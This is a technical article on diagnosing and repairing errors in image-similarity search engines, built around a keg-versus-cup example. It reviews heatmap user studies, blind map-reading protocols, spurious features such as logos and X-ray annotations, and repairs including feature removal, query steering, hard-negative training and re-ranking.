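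The boxes helped people judge both classifiers' labels for bird species. People who saw the boxes for CHM-Corr judged 69.7 percent of its labels correctly, compared with 65.7 percent when the boxes were hidden. They rejected 53.5 percent of its wrong labels. People who saw no explanation of an ordinary classifier rejected 41.2 percent, and people who saw whole similar images rejected only 33.2 percent. Similar images made wrong labels look convincing, and the same could happen in image search, where the result is itself a similar image.

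Part of the improvement came from people being more suspicious of the classifier. People who saw the boxes accepted its correct labels 86 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for those who saw no explanation. With everyday photographs, the boxes made no significant difference. These classifiers also used the matches to reach their decisions, so a table computed afterwards for an ordinary search engine may be less informative.

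More recent studies also give mixed results:

- *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied a classifier's answers on five images and then predicted its answers on seven new ones. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse than no explanation at all.
- *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested a model whose detected concepts people could correct. Experts who also had heatmaps were right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent without them, but the sample was small and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09).
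- *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports that people reliably told right answers from wrong ones using heatmaps built into a model that answers questions about documents.

The last result may depend on the task. A person can read a marked line of text and check it against the question, but can't tell from a marked keg which of its properties the engine matched.

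### Practitioners looking for planted faults

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) asked 18 machine learning practitioners to work out why a model was failing, which none of the experiments above did. In the study, at Delft University of Technology, each practitioner had an hour to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready to release, and thought aloud while working.

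The researchers had planted faults in the training data. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the classifier learned to identify the bird by the cactus. The practitioners could inspect heatmaps, lists of the features the classifier used most, its error rates for each species, and an expert's notes on what distinguishes the birds.

Participants found an average of 3.5 faults along with a suitable fix, and some found seven. Three experienced practitioners found fewer than two because they didn't usually inspect a model's features in their work. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it shows how people used the tools but not how many faults the tools helped them find. The researchers also directed everyone to four specific failures towards the end.

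The practitioners concentrated on visible errors and rarely considered that a correct answer might rest on the wrong feature, such as water in photographs of hooded mergansers, a kind of duck. An engineer who maps only bad image searches could miss the same problem. If the engine finds the right keg because both photographs show a steel counter, that search won't appear in the list of errors.

Some practitioners also assumed that whatever the heatmap marked in a correctly classified image was a relevant feature, and then dismissed whatever it marked in misclassified images. Others settled on an explanation after seeing very few images. One decided early that the classifier relied too much on colour, looked at other species in a way that supported this idea, and stopped searching for other faults. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though we can't tell from one case how common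 it is.

### Why a marked outline is so convincing

Someone who already suspects a shape match is especially likely to misread a map as confirming it, because many maps have bright edges for reasons unrelated to shape. If the engine matched a cup by its gloss, the map can mark the highlight down the cup's side. Maps made by covering parts of the image with grey can also mark edges, because the grey changes an edge's contrast with the background.

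*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) illustrates how easily people infer a cause from a marked region. A classifier mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the heatmap marked the tail. The paper suggests users may conclude that the tail looked like a hammerhead's. That could be true, but the map would look the same if the classifier had responded to the tail's colour or the water around it.

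A bright outline is evidence for a shape match only if it appears more often when shape caused the match than when something else did. Suppose, using invented figures, that it appears in 90 percent of maps when shape was the cause and in 75 percent when it wasn't. An engineer who thought a shape match was 50 percent likely should then raise that to only about 55 percent. Someone who has never looked at maps of other kinds of match can't estimate how often the outline appears when shape isn't the cause.

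### A protocol for reading maps blind

A few precautions make it harder for people to see only what they expect. They require a colleague to prepare the maps and hide the answers.

1. **Write down the rival explanations before opening a map.** For the keg and the cup, these include outline, gloss, colour, background and position in the frame. *DEXTER* (2025) provides a useful model. Its questionnaire asked people whether a marked area resembled another image in shape, colour, texture, material, meaning or context, and also offered "several elements" and "none".
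2. **Hide which result was wrong.** Anyone can see that a cup isn't a keg, so the colleague should mix failed searches with successful ones, label the two results A and B, and hide their scores and order. The reader then doesn't know whether the engine made a mistake. A map dominated by regions that favour one result may still give the order away.
3. **Include maps from a randomised model.** Replacing the network's weights with random numbers was earlier a test of the mapping method, but here it tests the reader. Each reader should see only one version of each picture, with the colours scaled alike. If readers choose "outline" for 18 of 20 real maps and 15 of 20 random ones, most of what they see comes from the photographs.
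4. **Score predictions about edited images.** Before anyone runs the edits, the reader predicts whether the margin will rise, fall or stay about the same when the cup becomes matte or turns into a dish. A second group makes the same predictions from the pictures alone.

The last step needs the comparison group because people may predict well without any map. If each group makes 100 independent predictions and about 70 percent are right, a gap of less than 13 percentage points could easily be chance. A single engineer with only a few errors to examine can't detect a small benefit this way, but writing the predictions down still makes it harder to reinterpret a failed one afterwards.

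Parts of this protocol have precedents. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people named the object a heatmap pointed to before they learned the answer. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) showed 65 graduate students maps in random order without revealing which model had produced them. The students rated how sufficient and trustworthy the maps seemed and picked the most comprehensible ones, but didn't have to find any errors. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) scored predictions and varied how much of each heatmap was correct, from 100 down to 55 percent, but it used charts of data over time rather than photographs. Nobody appears to have tested the full protocol on image search, so its value for finding the cause of a bad result is still unknown.

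## Moving from one error to a pattern and a repair

If the matte cup keeps its lead over the second keg but the dish loses it, an upright outline caused that mistake. The engine may still have no general problem with outlines. The third keg, in a wooden jacket, lost to the same cup by the same margin, even though outline contributed nothing to that result. One pair of results therefore supports only a hypothesis about the engine. A repair changes every search, so an engineer first needs to know how often the mistake occurs and what the successful searches depend on.

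### Counting the confusions

The first step is a table with the query's category in the rows and the category of the highest-ranked wrong result in the columns. Suppose 500 searches for kegs put a cup first 40 times and a saucepan first 10 times. Cups cause more of the errors, but if the shop sells 8,000 cups and 500 saucepans, each saucepan is four times as likely as each cup to displace a keg. The searches should be a random sample from the log rather than a set of complaints, because customers are more likely to complain about absurd results than about near misses.

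Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, made a table like this for shapes. Their queries were written descriptions, such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon", and the database held 13,244 simple drawings of three coloured shapes each. CLIP put the right drawing first for only 3.5 percent of the queries. The researchers then counted how often one shape replaced another while the colour stayed the same. The errors clustered in a few pairs, most often pentagons with hexagons, but also frequently stars with triangles and squares with hexagons.

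Holding colour fixed keeps colour errors out of the count. A shop can do something similar by counting only searches in which a steel cup displaced a steel keg, so a difference in finish can't explain the result.

Some error patterns don't follow categories. *CouCE* (2026), which retrains image search models to ignore irrelevant features, shows examples from a standard model's searches for birds and cars. The wrong birds shared a habitat with the query, and the wrong cars shared its paint or viewing angle. A table of confused species would not reveal the shared habitat, so it helps to also record each result's background, paint and viewing angle.

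### Comparing failures with successes

The engineer should map correct results alongside the errors. The margin works for both, as long as the engineer calculates it with the highest-scoring wrong result when a search succeeds.

Suppose the query's body favours the cup in 18 of 20 failed keg searches and in 17 of 20 successful ones. The similar counts would give little support to the outline hypothesis, even though the failures alone seem to confirm it. The failures might differ from the successes mainly in whether the valve is visible, and most keg searches would already succeed despite the outline.

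Averaging the maps pixel by pixel works for chest X-rays, which all show the body in roughly the same position, but not for product photographs. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, avoid this problem by keeping one picture fixed and adding up the maps of its similarity to every other image in its class. For one landmark, the total highlighted a clock on the façade, and for one hotel it highlighted the headboard. An engineer could likewise take one photograph of a keg and add up its margin maps for all the cups that outranked the right result. To combine different queries, it is easier to total the shares for the body, the top and the background, and compare those totals across searches.

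Stylianou and colleagues also measured how many channels a match depends on. In a face recognition network, the ten largest contributions accounted for less than 30 percent of the similarity between two pictures of the same person, averaged over 1,000 pairs. A real engine's response to an upright outline is probably spread over many channels too, which would make it harder to remove than the single-channel response in the running example.

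### Searching with only the suspected region

A map suggests which region of the query caused the match, and searching with only that region shows what else the region matches. To do this, Stylianou and colleagues sort the database by the region's share of each similarity score. They take these shares directly from the query's first-order map for each result.

| Part of the query used | Cup | Second keg | Third keg |
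|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Top | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole image | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The rest of the list helps show what the engine is matching. If the keg's body also brings up ceramic vases, wooden posts and plastic bottles, the results share little besides an upright outline. If it brings up kettles and mixing bowls, the engine is more likely to be matching the shine.

This search still compares the region with each whole image in the results. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) compares it with regions of other images. The user highlights part of an image, and the software slides a window of the same shape over the feature map of every image in the database and returns the closest matches.

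They tried this on a classifier that had correctly identified an enlarged heart in a chest X-ray. When they highlighted the heart, X-rays of other patients with the condition tended to score higher than those of patients without it, but when they highlighted a lung, the two groups had almost identical scores. The heart region therefore held information about the condition that the lung region did not.

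Ulrich and Fong describe their tool as qualitative and recommend pairing it with measurements. As with any patch matching, two regions can match closely and still have little effect on the engine's score.

Patch searches can also find a flaw that recurs throughout a collection. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) groups the patch vectors of a whole dataset by similarity and uses one group to find the same artefact in many pictures. If the keg and the cup matched because of a supplier's watermark, this kind of search could list every other product with that watermark.

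### Testing the pattern on new pairs

The engineer can't confirm a hypothesis with the same searches that suggested it, so they should set aside some failed searches before looking at any maps and apply the matte, dish and silhouette edits to those.

A hypothesis about a pattern should predict mistakes that nobody has looked for yet. If the engine gives too much weight to upright outlines, it should also confuse fire extinguishers with vacuum flasks. If it confuses only kegs and cups, a more likely cause is the training pairs, such as those created when users save both to a board for a home bar.

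A search team can also test whether the whole procedure finds a known fault. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) describes a tool that groups a medical classifier's errors. The researchers planted faults in the training data and checked whether the tool found them. In one case, they made X-rays without a collapsed lung more likely to show a medical device, with a correlation of 0.7. The search team could train a copy of its engine on pairs that match objects by outline alone, then ask a colleague who doesn't know about the change to diagnose it.

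### When correct results rest on the wrong evidence

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which traces a similarity score back to pairs of regions, to look for matches that are right for the wrong reason. They call this problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, reports in a news item, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, that their 2024 preprint later became an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

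Their first case was COVID-19 detection. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from before the pandemic with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed COVID-19. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, computed the embeddings, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on top. Such a classifier can be written as a weighted sum of similarity scores,

f(x) = Σ αᵢ · s(x, xᵢ) + θ

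where the xᵢ are training images, and the weights αᵢ and the constant θ come from training. Any fault in the similarity scores can therefore pass into the diagnosis.

The classifier's accuracy was 88.6 percent, averaged over positive and negative cases. BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-19 X-rays had matched because of written annotations on the images, not the lungs. The matches were correct, since both patients in each pair had the disease, but the annotations were unrelated to it.

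The overall accuracy hid a large difference between the two sources. The classifier got every older X-ray right, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the negative X-rays from GitHub. In maps averaged over each group, annotations in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The older X-rays had these annotations and the GitHub negatives had different ones, which may explain the difference. The 40 percent represents ten errors out of only 25 X-rays, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 59 percent.

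The second case used photographs of eight kinds of truck. Some pictures of garbage trucks had a written logo in the lower left corner, and BiLRP showed that CLIP matched them partly by that logo. A classifier built on CLIP's embeddings correctly labelled 85.0 percent of the original test photographs. When the researchers added a similar logo to every photograph, accuracy fell to 80.5 percent, and 55.1 percent of the errors were trucks mislabelled as garbage trucks. Three other models lost less than one percentage point, so the logo had not simply made the pictures harder to recognise.

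A similar problem occurred with photographs of people holding fish. CLIP matched the pictures by the people's faces, and two models trained on images alone matched them by the people's bodies. The accuracy of one of those two, Barlow Twins, fell from 83.1 to 75.6 percent on a test that included only photographs with people, reweighted so that a person's presence gave less of a clue to the species.

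A shop's engine that matches kegs by the brewery's name would similarly seem to work until the brewery changed its label.

### Removing features

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing feature maps from an early layer, starting with those that responded most to text. The table gives the percentage of trucks classified correctly.

| Feature maps removed | Original photographs | Logo on every photograph |
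|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps recovered the lost accuracy with no visible drawback. Removing 20 also made the logo irrelevant, but it lowered accuracy by about four points on both sets. An engineer who checked only whether the logo still mattered would have rated removing 20 maps as highly as removing ten. The test had 400 photographs, so the difference between 85.0 and 85.2 percent is one photograph of a truck. The researchers reported no similar repair for the X-ray model.

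A later paper, *Dyslexify* (2025), removes text-reading components from newer versions of CLIP. These models are transformers, which move information between image patches through many parallel units called attention heads. The method ranks the heads by how much of their attention falls on patches with writing. It switches them off in that order, skips any that don't help, and stops before accuracy on a set of ordinary photographs falls by a full percentage point.

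This raised five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points on three sets of real photographs of objects with misleading words attached. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly stayed within one point of the original. The largest drop was 1.74 points, in recognizing types of aircraft.

Switching off a head for every image is cruder than necessary. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, suppress a head only when

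(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where φ is the strength of the head's output for the current image, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on pictures without text, and θ is a threshold. Averaged over five models, one version of their method that always suppressed the chosen heads raised accuracy on one set of mislabelled objects from 55.1 to 69.9 percent, at a cost of 1.0 point on ordinary photographs. The conditional version reached 67.7 percent and cost only 0.2 points. On the largest model, the conditional rule reduced the cost from 2.9 points to 0.4.

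These losses come from object-naming tests, which rarely require reading. A shop that needs to tell a 200-millilitre package from a 250-millilitre one could lose much more by suppressing text.

A search engine's sensitivity to outlines would be harder to remove than its sensitivity to text. People recognise most products partly by their shape, and nobody appears to have found a small set of components in an engine that responds to outlines and little else.

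### Changing the weight of the outline

In the running example, the engineer can halve the outline channel's weight rather than remove the channel. This lowers the cup's score to ½ × 6 − 1 = 2 and leaves the second keg at 4, so the keg ranks first.

Reducing the weight on outline can make other searches worse. Suppose a shopper photographs a tall steel vase with the average vector (2, 2, 0) and wants another vase. A ceramic vase with (3, 0, 0) scores 6 and a steel mixing bowl with (0, 2, 0) scores 4, so the engine correctly ranks the vase first. If the weight on outline is halved, the ceramic vase's score drops to 3 and the bowl ranks first.

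A smaller change avoids the new mistake. If w is the outline's weight, the second keg beats the cup when 6w − 1 < 4, so w must be below 5/6. The vase beats the bowl when 6w > 4, so w must also be above 2/3. A weight of 0.75 satisfies both.

Changing the outline weight doesn't help the third keg, because it has the same value as the cup on the outline channel. A weight of 2.5 on the valve channel would put both kegs ahead of the cup, but in other searches it could favour any object with a valve. The table compares these changes with two kinds of re-ranking.

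| Repair | Cup | Second keg | Third keg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Outline weight of 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Outline weight of 0.75 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Valve weight of 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Re-ranking by matching patches | 0.89 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 2 for another category | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The engine can apply a new weight to the query alone, so the index doesn't need to be rebuilt. Halving the outline channel changes the query's vector from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1), which gives the same dot products as halving that channel in every stored image. The keg also ranks first by cosine with this query.

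### Steering the query

Steering means shifting the query's embedding in a chosen direction. Prakash and colleagues find the direction by subtracting the embedding of one description from that of another, such as "toppled bottle" from "upright bottle". They add a multiple of this difference to the query and search again.

They chose pentagons and hexagons as a test case because CLIP confused these most often. They report that steering improved retrieval of the coloured drawings, with "especially strong gains", but they plot the results without giving a number for the pentagon–hexagon pair.

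Their tests on computer-generated scenes with several objects show the side effects more clearly. CLIP had often retrieved scenes with the right attributes on the wrong objects. Steering corrected all 314 such errors that involved colour, material or size, but the share of searches with the right scene among the first ten results fell from 23.0 to 14.4 percent. When the researchers steered every object in the query at once and averaged the results, 998 of 1,000 queries got worse on at least one attribute.

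They couldn't apply steering to any of the 94 shape errors, because the shape was part of the object's name, such as "sphere" or "cube", rather than a separate attribute. That makes steering less promising for the keg and the cup, although an image query might allow a shape direction that a written one doesn't. A steering test should therefore measure the whole search as well as the attribute it is meant to correct.

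### Training on hard negatives

Retraining can change what the engine treats as similar. A hard negative is a non-matching pair of images with a high similarity score, like the keg and the cup. The network learns little about such cases from ordinary training pairs. In the contrastive penalty described earlier, with a scaling factor of 10 and no offset, a non-matching pair with a cosine of 0.645 has a penalty of about 6.5, while one with a cosine of −0.5 has a penalty of only 0.007 and hardly affects training.

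*Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model that matches images with long captions. In batches of 128, the standard penalty fell below 0.00001 within the first few dozen steps, long before the model could separate the hard pairs. Adding thousands of random images of other objects to the training data would therefore help much less than adding the cups that outranked kegs.

Too many hard negatives also cause problems. *Semantic Hardness Is Not Visual Hardness* (2026) reports that in sign-language video search, adding more hard negatives kept improving fine distinctions but gradually made coarse retrieval worse. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on hard negatives became oversensitive to caption changes, including those that kept the meaning. The fine-tuning also lowered the scores of the original, correct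 captions.

Training only on keg–cup pairs could similarly teach an engine to lower the score of any keg that looks a little like a cup. The training data should also contain difficult matching pairs, such as an upright keg paired with a keg that is lying down or in a jacket.

Most of this evidence comes from searches that compare text with images or video. *CouCE* is closer to the keg and cup example because it retrains models that compare photographs. In its examples, the retrained model found the right bird species against varied backgrounds and made fewer errors due to a car's paint or viewing angle.

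### Re-ranking the results

Re-ranking leaves the embeddings unchanged and reorders a shortlist of perhaps 50 or 100 results by a second score. This score can compare parts of images instead of whole images. In the running example, it can match each patch in the query to the most similar patch in the result by cosine similarity, then add up the similarities. The cup scores 0.89, all from the match between its body and the query's, because nothing in the cup resembles the valve. The second keg scores 0.45 for its body and 1 for its valve, and its total of 1.45 puts it first. If the patch vectors were not scaled to length one, the cup would still win by 24 to 16. The third keg loses either way because its valve is hidden.

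Prakash and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which each object in the query is matched to exactly one object in the candidate. This raised the share of searches that ranked the right image first from 3.5 to 16.4 percent on the drawings, and from 42.8 to 78.4 percent on street scenes with long captions.

Two things limit how much a shop can infer from these gains. The method took the objects in every image from existing annotations, so it worked as if the whole catalogue had complete and accurate descriptions. The paper also lists identical baseline results for SigLIP and CLIP on three datasets, which is very unlikely for two different models and suggests an error in the tables.

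Re-ranking also can't recover a result that isn't on the shortlist. In one of the paper's experiments, the shortlist of 50 candidates included the right scene for 52.2 percent of queries. A related matching method put that scene in the top ten for 52.1 percent of queries, almost the maximum possible.

Re-ranking by category is simpler. Subtracting 2 from the score of every result that isn't a keg lowers the cup's score to 3 and puts both kegs ahead. This works whatever caused the match, but it depends on recognising the query's category. Wayfair's fine-tuned model got the category wrong about a fifth of the time, so a strict filter with similar accuracy would hide the right products in about a fifth of searches. A modest penalty does less damage when the category is wrong, because a result with a large lead can still come first.

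### Changing the definition of a match

Sometimes the engine is doing what its developers trained it to do, and only some users see a mistake. No single outline weight can satisfy both the shopper and the designer collecting upright forms, so a site that serves both could offer one search for the same kind of product and another for similar shapes, each with its own ranking rule.

The drawback is that users must make an extra choice, or the site must guess what they want. The team may also be tempted to reduce the error count by redefining mistakes as correct results. Before counting the errors again, it should decide what counts as a correct result for each kind of search, then apply the same definitions to the old engine and the new one.

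### Measuring the cost of a repair

The fairest comparison runs both versions of the engine on the same searches and counts how many change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Three sets of searches are useful:

- failed searches of the suspected kind that played no part in designing the repair
- successful searches that depend on the same feature, such as searches for vases, bottles and lamps if the repair weakens outline
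- a random sample of everyday searches, which shows how common each effect is

The random sample matters because a repair that fixes most outline errors can still break more searches than it fixes. Suppose that out of 10,000 searches, 200 fail because the engine matches by outline and 8,000 succeed. A repair that corrects 60 percent of the outline errors fixes 120 searches. If it also breaks 2 percent of the successful ones, it causes 160 new failures, leaving the engine with 40 more failures than before.

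A repair can also cause new failures that are rare enough to miss. If none of 100 previously successful searches fails after the repair, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence takes about 300 previously successful searches with no failures.

The test images should come from a different source than the training images. *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) fine-tuned a SigLIP model, and the model's retrieval results kept improving on the fine-tuning data while they declined on Flickr photographs. A shop that tests a retrained engine only on its own studio pictures could miss the same decline on customers' photographs.

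The engineer should also repeat the region search after the repair. Ulrich and Fong did this with a classifier that another team had edited to treat snow-covered roads like asphalt. A patch of snowy road matched snow and ice before the edit, and its matches included asphalt and several cars afterwards. If the keg's body still brings up mostly vases and bottles, the engine is still matching by outline, and the second keg may have moved up for some other reason.
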